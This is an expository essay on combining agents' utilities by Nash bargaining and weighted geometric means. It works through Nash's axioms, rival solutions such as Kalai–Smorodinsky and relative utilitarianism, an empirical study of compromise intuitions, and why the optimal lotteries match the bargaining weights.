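# Combining conflicting objectives by Nash bargaining and geometric means, and the mixed actions that result

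## What does it mean to combine several agents' utilities?

Preference aggregation is the problem of making one choice on behalf of several agents who rank the options differently. It is a topic in both social choice theory and bargaining theory. The agents are usually people, but they can also be firms, states, or the separate goals of a single person. A common approach is to express each agent's satisfaction as a number and then combine these numbers into one. Utilitarians add them. Multiplying them instead often leads to a different choice.

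The idea of multiplying utilities comes from bargaining theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two equally skilled bargainers who must both consent to a deal. He derived from a short list of axioms that they should expect the deal with the largest product of their gains. Other writers have since extended the idea to a single agent. Baqaee, in *Intertemporal Choice*, applies bargaining methods to the periods of one decision-maker's life and derives a weighted geometric average of the periods' utilities, instead of the standard arithmetic average. Garrabrant (2022), in the essay series *Geometric Rationality*, groups Nash's rule with certain methods of betting and learning, all of which tend to maximise a geometric average.

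### Utility functions and their arbitrary units

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the numbers get their meaning from an agent's choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this with three holidays. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether she thinks Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering her a ticket that leads to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise to Amsterdam, and varying p until she is indifferent between the ticket and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at p = 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 3/4 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

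That last step relies on expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities; here it is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. An expected-utility maximiser ranks all lotteries by their expected utility under a single utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent does this exactly when its preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists. One of them is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C.

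The choice of 0 and 1 for the traveller's utilities was arbitrary, though. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the new numbers would represent the same preferences. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to temperature before the discovery of an absolute zero. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and twenty is 68, so the second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Comparisons of differences do hold on both scales. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal when converted to Fahrenheit.

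The zero and unit of a single agent's utility function can be chosen freely because they don't affect the agent's choices between lotteries. This freedom becomes a problem when we compare two agents. Suppose two travellers both rank the cities as above and are both indifferent at 3/4. Cardiff may be the holiday of a lifetime for one, while the other finds all three cities dreary and Cardiff the least so. They would still make identical choices between lotteries, so their utility functions can't justify the claim that a point on one traveller's scale is worth as much as a point on the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such comparisons between people have no meaning without further assumptions. Those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the travellers' preferences.

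### What the agents can reach together

Two friends, Ann and Bob, want to spend Saturday together and are choosing between a concert, a meal and a hike. If they fail to agree, each spends the day alone. The utilities they would get in that case are called the disagreement point, and both friends set theirs at zero. Measured as gains over a Saturday alone, the concert is worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Bob, the meal is worth 4 to each of them, and the hike is worth 1 to Ann and 6 to Bob.

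Nash measured gains in the same way. In his example two men, Bill and Jack, barter small goods such as a book, a pen and a knife. If they don't trade, Bill keeps goods worth 12 to him and Jack keeps goods worth 6 to him. After the trade that Nash recommends, Bill holds goods worth 24 to him and Jack holds goods worth 11 to him. Nash multiplies the gains, 12 and 5, not the totals. Setting the zero at disagreement still leaves each man's unit free. Whether disagreement is always the right zero, and how much the choice matters, are separate questions. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that disagreement has a special status partly because any one party can bring it about by refusing, while an agreement needs everybody's consent.

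Ann and Bob can also leave the decision to chance. A mixture, or lottery, is a probability distribution over actions. If they toss a fair coin between the concert and the hike, Ann's expected gain is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and Bob's is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5. Let U_i be agent i's expected gain, so that each mixture yields a pair (U_1, U_2), which can be plotted as a point with Ann's gain across and Bob's gain up. The feasible set is the set of all pairs they can reach. Without lotteries it consists of a few isolated points, and lotteries fill in the space between them. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, shows that if the pairs x and y are feasible, then so is every pair αx + (1 − α)y, since the players can plan to carry out x with probability α and y with probability 1 − α. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its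 points. This argument assumes that the players can bind themselves to the draw. If Bob walks away whenever the coin comes up "concert", they cannot reach the points between the two outcomes.

The larger feasible set changes which choices are Pareto-efficient. A choice is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible choice makes some agent better off and none worse off. If Ann and Bob must pick one of the three plans, all three are efficient, because any switch hurts one of them. If they instead draw lots, with probability 3/8 for the concert and 5/8 for the hike, Ann's expected gain is 4, the same as from the meal, and Bob's is 4.125, slightly more than from the meal. So the meal is no longer efficient. If the probability of the concert rises to 0.38, both friends do strictly better than with the meal.

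### Adding and multiplying

Efficiency rules out some mixtures and leaves a great many, from a certain concert to a certain hike. Picking one means trading Ann's gains against Bob's. Each agent first receives a weight w_i, which stands for its share of bargaining power, and the weights sum to 1. The weighted sum of the expected gains is

Σ w_i U_i = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + … + w_n U_n

and their weighted geometric mean is

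Π U_i^{w_i} = U_1^{w_1} × U_2^{w_2} × … × U_n^{w_n}.

The weighted geometric mean is also called the Nash product, and the feasible mixture that maximizes it is the Nash solution. The weights are exponents, so the gain of an agent with more power gets a larger exponent. For two agents with equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product U_1 × U_2. Taking a square root never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, so for Ann and Bob one can compare the products directly. Halving doesn't change the order either, so one can also compare sums instead of arithmetic means.

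In Kıbrıs's definition, the rule compares only options that leave nobody below the disagreement point. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an essay that rebuilds Garrabrant's ideas step by step, points out that the product of two losses is positive, so without this restriction an option that harms both parties could score highest.

Suppose for now that Ann and Bob choose one of their three plans outright, giving their utilities equal weight. The table gives the totals, first with the original numbers and then with Bob's unit doubled.

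| Plan | Gains (Ann, Bob) | Sum | Product | Gains, Bob's unit doubled | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 9, 1 | **10** | 9 | 9, 2 | 11 | 18 |
| Meal | 4, 4 | 8 | **16** | 4, 8 | 12 | **32** |
| Hike | 1, 6 | 7 | 6 | 1, 12 | **13** | 12 |

With the original numbers, the sum is largest for the concert, at 10, and the product is largest for the meal, at 16 against 9 and 6. Doubling Bob's numbers doesn't change his preferences, since he would still accept and refuse exactly the same lotteries. But the sum is now largest for the hike, at 13 against 11 and 12, so a change in notation has moved the friends from Ann's favourite plan to the one she likes least. The product is still largest for the meal.

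Multiplying agent i's gains by a positive number a multiplies the geometric mean of every option by a^{w_i}, so the order of the options stays the same. In the weighted sum, the same change turns w_i U_i into w_i a U_i, which has the same effect as multiplying agent i's weight by a and leaving the other weights unchanged. So when utilities are added, each agent's influence depends on the choice of units, which the agents' preferences do not determine.

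*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* gives an example in which Alice earns dollars, Bob earns yen, and their team wants to maximize the product of their incomes. The product is measured in dollar-yen, but the team doesn't need an exchange rate to find the arrangement that maximizes it. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The Union gains 1 − t and the candidate gains t, so the product (1 − t)t is largest at t = 1/2. If the Union's payoff is doubled to 2(1 − t), the product is still largest at t = 1/2. The sum of the original payoffs is 1 at every tariff, so it can't be used to choose one. After the doubling, the sum is 2 − t, which is largest at t = 0, where the candidate gains nothing.

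The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, so they can be chosen for convenience. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) divides each player's utility by the most that player could get. Ann's 9 and Bob's 6 both become 1, and the meal still has the largest product. Garrabrant uses the same freedom in *Respecting your Local Preferences*, where one person has two goals, saving the world with weight 2/3 and playing video games with weight 1/3. The utility of saving the world has an astronomically large coefficient, which would determine the choice if the utilities were added but drops out when the goals bargain by Nash's rule.

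Many authors write the Nash product with logarithms, which turn products into sums and exponents into factors:

log Π U_i^{w_i} = Σ w_i log U_i.

The logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so a mixture that maximises the product also maximises its logarithm, provided every agent's gain is positive. (As a gain shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit and the product goes to zero.) The logarithmic form makes it easier to see that the rule responds to proportional changes. Going from the concert to the meal divides Ann's gain by 2.25 and multiplies Bob's by 4, which raises the product at equal weights. Going from the meal to the hike divides Ann's gain by 4 and multiplies Bob's by only 1.5, which lowers it. Doubling a unit doesn't change these ratios, but moving the zero would, as with the temperatures, so the rule can use ratios only because the disagreement point has fixed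 the zero.

One must average over the lottery to get each agent's expected gain before multiplying the gains (or taking logarithms). The fair coin between concert and hike gives expected gains of 5 and 3.5, so its product is 17.5, compared with 9 for the concert alone, 6 for the hike alone and 16 for the meal. The best mixture gives the concert a probability of 43/80, about 54 per cent, and the hike the rest. The expected gains are then 5.3 and about 3.31, with a product of about 17.56. Once lotteries are available, the Nash solution for Ann and Bob is therefore to draw lots between two plans that each suit one of them, instead of choosing the meal, which they both quite like.

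This could not happen with a sum. The coin toss has a sum of 8.5, the average of the concert's 10 and the hike's 7, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* makes the same point about any expected-utility maximiser, for which some single action is always at least as good as the best lottery. Ann and Bob are each expected-utility maximisers, but if they multiply their utilities, it is not obvious that the pair is one too, because together they rank a lottery strictly above every outcome it can lead to. The essay nevertheless describes such a team as acting like a single agent.

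It is not clear how far that description holds. A group that multiplies its members' utilities might act like a single agent with a goal, or more like a standing agreement among several agents who still want different things. To judge, we need to know which lotteries the group ends up with when its members' goals conflict, and how much each member gets from them.

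## Why multiply utilities instead of adding them?

The units in which Ann and Bob express their utilities don't affect which option has the largest product. This is a good reason not to add raw utilities, but it doesn't by itself justify multiplying, because the friends could also remove the units by dividing each person's gains by the most that person could get, and then add the results. The best-known argument for multiplying comes from Nash's axioms.

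### Nash's axioms

The conditions apply to a bargaining rule, which picks one point from every feasible set that the agents might face. There are four:

- Efficiency: the rule never picks a point if another feasible point would give every agent more.
- Symmetry: if swapping the agents leaves the feasible set unchanged, the rule gives them equal gains. Nash used this to express equal bargaining skill.
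- Scale invariance: replacing an agent's utility u by au + b, with a positive, changes the numbers but not the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks a point from a large set, and the set then shrinks without losing that point, the rule still picks it.

Nash built scale invariance into his set-up rather than listing it among his assumptions. Kıbrıs lists it as a separate axiom.

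The last axiom is the least obvious. Suppose Ann and Bob agree on the Nash solution, the draw between the concert and the hike, and then learn that the restaurant is closed. Under the axiom they keep to the draw, because the meal they can no longer have wasn't part of it.

### The proof

Nash proved the theorem for two agents, and the same steps work for any number n. If the feasible set is convex and bounded, includes its boundary, and contains a point where every agent gains, then exactly one point in it has the largest product. Two points can't tie for the largest, because the point halfway between them would have a larger product. For example, (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have product 4, but the point halfway between them, (2.5, 2.5), has product 6.25. Every agent gains at the point with the largest product, so we can choose each agent's unit to make that gain exactly 1, which makes the largest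 product 1 as well. For Ann and Bob, this means dividing her utilities by 5.3 and his by 3.3125.

The next step is to show that no feasible point has a sum above n. Suppose that some point y did. The agents could then also reach every point on the straight line from (1, …, 1) to y, since the set is convex. After a fraction t of the way, agent i's gain is 1 + t(y_i − 1), and the product of the gains is

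Π (1 + t(y_i − 1)) = 1 + t(Σ y_i − n) + terms in t² and higher powers.

Since we supposed that Σ y_i − n is positive, the product exceeds 1 when t is small enough for the higher powers of t to be negligible. This contradicts the choice of units. For example, with two agents and y = (3, 0), moving a tenth of the way from (1, 1) to y gives (1.2, 0.9), whose product is 1.08.

So for two agents, no feasible point lies above the line U_1 + U_2 = 2, and the feasible set touches this line at (1, 1). In the new units, the concert is worth 1.70 to Ann and 0.30 to Bob, and the hike is worth 0.19 to Ann and 1.81 to Bob. Each plan's utilities sum to exactly 2. The meal is worth 0.75 to Ann and 1.21 to Bob, for a sum of 1.96.

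Next, we draw a larger set that contains the feasible set, is bounded by the separating line and is symmetric between the agents. Nash used a square with one side on the line. In this larger set, symmetry requires the rule to give the agents equal gains, and efficiency requires the largest equal gains, which are 1 each. Since the feasible set is part of the larger set and contains (1, 1), independence of irrelevant alternatives means the rule must pick (1, 1) from the feasible set too. Scale invariance lets us return to the original units, where this is still the point with the largest product of gains.

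The product meets all four conditions. Giving every agent more would raise it, so its maximum is efficient. As before, changing an agent's units does not change which point maximizes the product. In a symmetric set, swapping the agents' gains at the best point gives a point in the set with the same product. Only one point has the largest product, so the two points are the same and the gains are equal. The best point of a set is also the best point of any subset that contains that point.

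The proof uses symmetry only to fix the point on the line. The weighted Nash rules satisfy all the other axioms, and Kıbrıs reports that no other rules do. If Ann has weight 2/3 and Bob 1/3, the best lottery gives the concert a probability of 91/120, about 76 per cent, so Ann expects 7.07 and Bob 2.21.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also derives the solution from a model of the negotiation itself, rather than from axioms. In the version that Kıbrıs describes, each of two players names the gain he wants. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. If not, they end up at the disagreement point with probability p, and otherwise receive their demands anyway. As p approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. Later economists obtained the same result from a game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a good, provided both are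 very patient. So self-interested bargainers could arrive at the largest product without caring about products or fairness. This is some support for the rule as a prediction about people, but it helps less when the agents are goals within one person, since goals don't make each other offers.

### A scale on which the sum and the minimum agree

Garrabrant (2022) reached the product of utilities by another route, starting from two moral positions. Each is a way to choose for a group from behind a veil of ignorance, where the chooser doesn't know which member he will turn out to be. A utilitarian maximises the average utility over the people he might be, while an egalitarian maximises the expected utility of whoever would be worst off.

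The utilitarian and the egalitarian both need to put everyone's utilities on one scale, and a bad scale leads either one to bad decisions. Garrabrant illustrates this with two *Sesame Street* characters. If Cookie Monster gets a huge amount of utility from every cookie, the utilitarian spends nearly everything on cookies. If Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and even the best possible world gives him only a tiny amount of utility, the egalitarian spends nearly everything on Oscar.

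But there is always a scale on which one choice is best by both standards, and that choice is the Nash solution. To see this, let the weights w_i be the probabilities of being each person, and let A be the mixture with the largest weighted Nash product. Choose the units so that everyone's expected utility from A is 1. Now suppose that some other mixture B had a higher weighted average, say 1 + ε. The group could follow B with probability p and A otherwise, which would give person i an expected utility of 1 + p(U_i(B) − 1). As p rises from zero, the weighted average rises at the rate ε. The weighted average of the logarithms rises at the same rate, because the logarithm has slope 1 at the point 1:

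d/dp Σ w_i log(1 + p(U_i(B) − 1)) = Σ w_i (U_i(B) − 1) = ε, at p = 0.

A already has the largest average logarithm, so no such B exists, and A is best for the utilitarian. A is also best for the egalitarian, because an option that gave everyone more than 1 would have an average above 1, which we have just ruled out.

In Ann and Bob's rescaled units, the concert, the hike and every mixture of the two have the same sum, 2, so the utilitarian accepts the Nash mixture but does not favor it over the other options. The egalitarian chooses the Nash mixture because it gives the worse-off friend 1, compared with 0.30 from the concert and 0.19 from the hike.

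This is the only scale that works, up to a common factor, if we also require that everyone ends up with the same utility. Suppose that a choice gives everyone a utility of 1 and no option has a weighted average above 1. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so no option has an average logarithm above log 1 = 0. The choice's average logarithm is exactly 0, so it has the largest product, and only one point does.

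If we require only that the worst-off person does as well as possible, other scales can work, though not with two people. Garrabrant's counterexample has three people. The first can get a utility of at most 1 whatever the others do, and the other two have utilities b and c with b² + c² ≤ 1. If we scale down the first person's utility until she is always the worst off, the egalitarian rule gives her as much as possible but doesn't determine the division between the other two. We can then rescale their utilities to make the utilitarian rule choose almost any efficient division between them.

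The idea goes back to Lloyd Shapley, who in 1969 treated the weights on players' utilities as prices, comparable to exchange rates between currencies. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution* recounts that he distinguished "efficiency" weights, for the largest sum, from "equity" weights, for equal utilities. It adds that Yaari later called these two criteria utilitarian and egalitarian.

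I think the argument, taken as a defence of utilitarianism, is weakest in how it sets the exchange rate between people's utilities. That rate depends on which options happen to be feasible, so it doesn't measure how much Ann enjoys music compared with Bob. A utilitarian who believes he knows the true rate has no reason to replace it with this one. Garrabrant recommends the Nash solution mainly to people who have no principled way of comparing utilities, though he adds that others might want it for fairness.

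### Do unavailable options matter?

Critics most often attack the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Independence and implementation* (2011) quotes the economist William Thomson, who calls it contraction independence and reports that Nash had some misgivings about it. For example, suppose two people divide 10 units of gain, and each can get anything from 0 to 10. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 5. If a new law caps the first person's gain at 5, the equal division is still feasible, so by the axiom it is still the solution. But the first person now gets her maximum, while the second gets only half of theirs. It isn't obvious that her lost options were irrelevant, because she might have used them to justify her claim to 5.

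Nash replied that if two rational people would agree on a certain bargain, they should also be willing to agree beforehand not to attempt any of the bargains they would reject. In his view, they lose nothing by promising this, and the promise leaves them with the smaller set. The reply works well if an option matters only for whether the agents will take it. A critic who thinks that options also support claims will say that the first person does lose something by making the promise.

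*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes different axioms for two people, which lead to a different solution. Each agent's best gain is the most they could get without leaving anyone below the disagreement point. The solution gives all agents the same fraction of their best gains and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the capped division, the best gains are 5 and 10, so the agents receive two thirds of these, 3.33 and 6.67. Ann and Bob's best gains are 9 and 6, so they would choose the concert with probability 16/31, about 52 per cent, and each would get 57 per cent of their best gain.

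Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with a condition called individual monotonicity, which requires that if the feasible set grows and the other agents' best gains stay the same, the remaining agent must not lose. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose two people can reach (10, 0), (0, 10), (7, 7) and any mixture of these. The Nash solution is (7, 7). If (10, 6) also becomes available, each person's best gain is still 10, and for any given gain to the first person, the second can have at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (10, 6), where the product is 60 instead of 49, and the second person drops from 7 to 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would raise both to about 7.14.

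The proof Kıbrıs gives for their rule roughly reverses Nash's. It first chooses units so that each agent's best gain is 1, which means the proposed solution gives both agents the same amount. Nash embedded the feasible set in a larger symmetric set and then shrank it, while this proof starts with a smaller symmetric set inside the feasible set and expands it. The smaller set has corners at the disagreement point, the proposed solution, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and symmetry and efficiency select the proposed solution from it. When the set is expanded to the full feasible set, monotonicity ensures that neither agent loses, and neither can gain because the proposed solution was already efficient.

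Both rules penalise caution, which might trouble people who want to use them for fairness. Utilities come from choices between lotteries, so they reflect attitudes to risk. In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, the candidate wants a high tariff. Suppose it becomes more averse to risk, so that its gain is √t instead of t. The tariff that maximises the product then falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives about 0.38. Both rules penalise caution in two-person bargaining generally, so a negotiator can profit from pretending to be bolder than he is.

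Some defenders of the product have tried to do without the disputed axiom. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* replaces it with a principle of justice named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. One distribution ranks above another under this principle if it would be better for everybody after we swap who gets which share. This principle and scale invariance are enough to single out the Nash solution.

For example, the meal originally gives Ann and Bob gains of (4, 4), and the concert gives them (9, 1). Dividing Ann's numbers by 3 doesn't change her preferences, and the gains become (1.33, 4) and (3, 1). If Ann and Bob then swap shares in the meal, they get (4, 1.33), which is better than the concert for both. With two agents, one can always find units that make this work for the option with the larger product, but never for the one with the smaller product. However, swapping shares makes most sense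 if a unit of Ann's utility is worth as much as a unit of Bob's, and this argument requires accepting the swap in whatever units produce a winner. Someone who doubts independence of irrelevant alternatives might well doubt this too.

### Adding after removing the units

Relative utilitarianism, the other main rival, still adds utilities, but first rescales each agent's utility to be 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at that agent's best attainable outcome. For Ann and Bob, the concert scores 9/9 + 1/6 = 1.17, while the meal and the hike both score 1.11, so the friends would go to the concert. Doubling Bob's numbers would not change the scores, because his best gain would double too.

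The table compares the rules when Ann and Bob can draw lots. All the mixtures are between the concert and the hike.

| Rule | Chance of the concert | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Depends on units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 100% | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| Largest minimum | 38% | 4.08 | 4.08 | Yes |
| Largest product (Nash) | 54% | 5.30 | 3.31 | No |
| Equal fractions (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 52% | 5.13 | 3.42 | No |
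| Relative utilitarianism | 100% | 9 | 1 | No |

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) defends relative utilitarianism by considering how an arbitrator should treat chance. Suppose she must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Under the Nash solution she flips a coin, and she strictly prefers this to giving the item to either person outright. No expected-utility maximiser can have that preference. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same problem.

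Peitler turns this into an axiom, no benefit of randomisation: if an option is best when lotteries are unavailable, it must still be among the best when they become available. The Nash rule breaks it in Ann and Bob's case, since the meal has the largest product of the three plans but loses to a lottery. Peitler proves that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with several more familiar ones, including efficiency, scale invariance and weakened forms of symmetry and of independence. (Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum from the demand that the group itself maximise expected utility, points the same way.)

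Many people will feel that the coin is fairer, and Peitler gives three reasons to discount this feeling. First, people may care about how a decision is made, and prefer losing a public coin flip to being passed over. But the public flip is then a different outcome with its own utilities, so we should test the feeling on a secret flip instead. Second, a coin stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but this doesn't matter if we assume the arbitrator is unbiased. Third, relative utilitarianism ranks both ways of awarding the item equally, so the arbitrator may still use a coin to break the tie. These replies explain some of the coin's appeal, but someone who thinks an equal chance is worth something even when nobody sees the flip won't be persuaded.

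Relative utilitarianism's normalisation also has a drawback. Suppose the hike is cancelled. Bob's best gain falls from 6 to 4, so the concert now scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 and the meal scores 4/9 + 1 = 1.44. The friends switch from the concert to the meal because they lost a plan they weren't going to follow. Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out this switch. Peitler's weaker version of the axiom permits it, because that version applies only when every agent's best gain stays the same.

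### What people choose

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which rule people find natural, a question the arguments above don't settle. The participants were American adults recruited online. Each imagined a local health department considering three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". Depending on the scenario, the proposals would shorten the wait for an appointment, shorten the journey, lower the cost of a visit or lengthen people's lives.

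In one scenario, a proposal saved the three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per visit, and another saved each group 51 dollars. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the equal one's product, 132,651, is about 13 times as large.

The researchers generated 19,657 scenarios in which every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The proposal with the largest sum differed from the one with the largest product in only 162 scenarios, or 0.8 per cent. They tested 18 of these, along with others in which the two rules agreed. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. Participants in one condition saw only numbers. Those in the other three also saw a bar chart whose area corresponded to the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume corresponded to the product, or both charts. Each condition produced 216 answers to scenarios where the rules disagreed and 132 to scenarios where they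 agreed.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose neither | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

Answers clearly favoured the product over the sum in every condition. The product did best with the area chart, which should have helped the sum if it helped either. The result without charts is harder to interpret, because many participants probably understood little from nine numbers alone. In that condition, when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of answers picked it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

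To test whether people simply like equality, Moore and colleagues compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for differences between groups. Participants preferred the option that maximised the product at every size of penalty for which the two rules disagreed. They also preferred it to the option that maximised the smallest benefit. *Perceptions of Compromise* (Moore, Levine and Choi, 2024) presents this work in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society.

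The team also tested GPT-4 on the same scenarios, and it favoured the product even more strongly than the people did. But when both rules ranked the same option highest, GPT-4 picked that option more often than chance only if its instructions described the steps for computing the product.

The experiment supports the product as a description of what people call a good compromise, but it can't show that they multiply. The study treated 101 dollars as almost twice as good as 51, but a participant who values the second 50 dollars less than the first could choose the equal proposal by adding up the benefits as he sees them. If the value of money grows with its logarithm, adding values and multiplying dollars always give the same answer. All three groups' benefits also came in the same unit, so the study did not test the product's main advantage over the sum. Participants had to pick one of three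 fixed proposals and could not choose a lottery between them, so the study provides no evidence on whether people would accept the lotteries that often maximize the product.

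## What does the product choose when each agent wants something different?

Ann and Bob's best lottery gave the concert a 54 per cent chance instead of an even one, because each friend got a little out of the other's favourite plan. Now suppose they get nothing from it. The concert is worth 9 to Ann and 0 to Bob, the hike is worth 0 to Ann and 6 to Bob, and the restaurant is closed. If they choose the concert with probability p, the product of their expected gains is

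9p × 6(1 − p) = 54p(1 − p).

The factor 54 is the same for every p, so it doesn't affect which p is best. The remaining factor, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 1/2, so Ann and Bob toss a fair coin. They would still do so if the concert were worth 9,000 to Ann.

### Why the probabilities equal the weights

The same thing happens with any number of agents. Suppose there are n agents and n actions, and only one action can happen at a time. Action i is a single-objective action: it gives agent i a gain of v_i, which is positive, and gives everyone else nothing. Under a mixture p, action i has probability p_i, so agent i's expected gain is p_i v_i. The Nash product is

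Π (p_i v_i)^{w_i} = Π v_i^{w_i} × Π p_i^{w_i}.

The first factor doesn't contain p, so the best mixture maximises the second factor, or equivalently its logarithm, Σ w_i log p_i. The only constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1.

This is a standard problem for Lagrange multipliers. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so an extra unit of probability must be worth the same amount, λ, wherever it goes. The derivative of w_i log p_i is w_i/p_i, which gives

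w_i/p_i = λ for every i.

Hence p_i = w_i/λ. The weights and the probabilities both sum to 1, so λ = 1 and

p_i = w_i.

Maximising the product gives each agent's favourite action a probability equal to that agent's weight. The values v_i don't affect these probabilities because the product responds to proportional changes in each agent's expected gain. Raising an action's probability from 10 to 11 per cent raises its agent's expected gain by a tenth, whether the action yields one unit or a million.

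A second proof also shows how much the agents lose by choosing a different mixture. The logarithm of the product at p = w exceeds its value at any other p by

Σ w_i log w_i − Σ w_i log p_i = Σ w_i log(w_i/p_i).

The right-hand side is the relative entropy of w and p, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative. To see this, note that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Therefore

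Σ w_i log(p_i/w_i) ≤ Σ w_i(p_i/w_i − 1) = Σ p_i − Σ w_i = 0,

with equality only if p_i = w_i for every i. For two agents with equal weights, a 60:40 lottery lowers the geometric mean of their gains by only 2 per cent. A 90:10 lottery lowers it by 40 per cent, and a certain choice lowers it to zero.

### Ten agents and ten resources

Suppose ten agents with equal weights each care about a different resource, such as dollars, bananas or pearls. Each action yields only one resource. The banana action yields 1,000 bananas, and every other action yields one unit of its resource.

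The Nash solution gives each action a probability of 1/10, for an expected total of 100.9 items. If we maximised the total instead, we would always choose bananas and collect 1,000 items. If we maximised the smallest expected gain, we would choose bananas with probability 1 in 9,001, and every agent would expect about a ninth of an item.

The agent who wants bananas benefits from the thousandfold yield, since he expects 100 bananas while the agent who wants pearls expects a tenth of a pearl. The larger yield would be a reason to choose his action more often, and the others less, only if we could compare the value of a banana to him with the value of a pearl to her.

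The product also gives no guidance unless the agents can use a lottery. Any single action leaves nine agents with a gain of zero, so all ten actions tie with a product of zero. A lottery that leaves out even one agent also has a product of zero, while every lottery that includes all ten, however lopsided, has a positive product. These products use expected gains, and a single draw still benefits only one agent.

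### A test for the best mixture

When an action benefits several agents, we can no longer read the probabilities off the weights. There is a general test, though. Let u_i(a) be agent i's gain from action a, and let U_i be the agent's expected gain under the mixture we want to test. We already know that if this mixture is the best one, and we choose units in which everyone gets 1 from it, no option has a weighted average above 1. In those units, action a gives agent i a gain of u_i(a)/U_i. Therefore

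Σ w_i u_i(a)/U_i ≤ 1 for every action a.

The two sides are equal for every action that has positive probability in the best mixture. Agent i's average gain over the mixture is U_i, so the left-hand side averages Σ w_i U_i/U_i = 1. The left-hand side is never above 1, so if it were below 1 for any action in the mixture, the average would also be below 1.

The test also works in the other direction, by the earlier argument. If every action scores at most 1, so does every mixture of actions, which means no mixture can have a larger product.

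Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, derive the same condition for donors who pool their money, where a donor's weight is the amount contributed. They use it to show that the agents can divide responsibility for the outcome. Suppose that each agent controls a share w_i of the total probability and assigns

w_i p_a u_i(a)/U_i

of it to action a, where p_a is the action's probability in the Nash solution. In other words, an agent who gets half of its expected gain from an action assigns half of its share to that action. Adding up these contributions gives p_a again, because the sum in the test equals 1 for every action in use. No agent's share goes to an action that is worthless to that agent. If everyone wants something different, each agent assigns its whole share to its own action, and we get p_i = w_i again.

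This formula also gives a way to compute the solution. The agents start with any mixture that gives every action some probability, reassign their shares by the formula, and repeat. Brandl and colleagues prove that the product converges to its maximum, adapting a result that Thomas Cover obtained for stock portfolios. If each action serves only one objective, one round is enough to reach the maximum.

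### When a compromise enters the mixture

Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient Compromising*, consider two partners choosing a restaurant. One ranks Italian food first, English second and Chinese third, and the other has the opposite ranking. The English restaurant is a compromise because both partners rank it second. Whether they should go there depends on how much each partner likes it compared with their favourite.

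In general, suppose we add a compromise action that gives agent i a gain of c_i. Without it, the best mixture has p_i = w_i, and the expected gains are U_i = w_i v_i. Applying the test to the compromise gives

Σ w_i c_i/(w_i v_i) = Σ c_i/v_i.

So the compromise enters the mixture exactly when Σ c_i/v_i exceeds 1. If the sum is below 1, the agents never use it.

The weights cancel because the threshold is a test of efficiency. Suppose the sum is 0.9. The agents could replace the compromise with a lottery that takes each action i with probability c_i/v_i. Agent i would still expect c_i, as under the compromise, and the remaining 0.1 of probability could be used to benefit someone. The compromise is therefore inefficient, however the agents divide their bargaining power. If the sum is above 1, no lottery over the single-objective actions can match the compromise for every agent. If it is exactly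 1, the compromise is equivalent to such a lottery.

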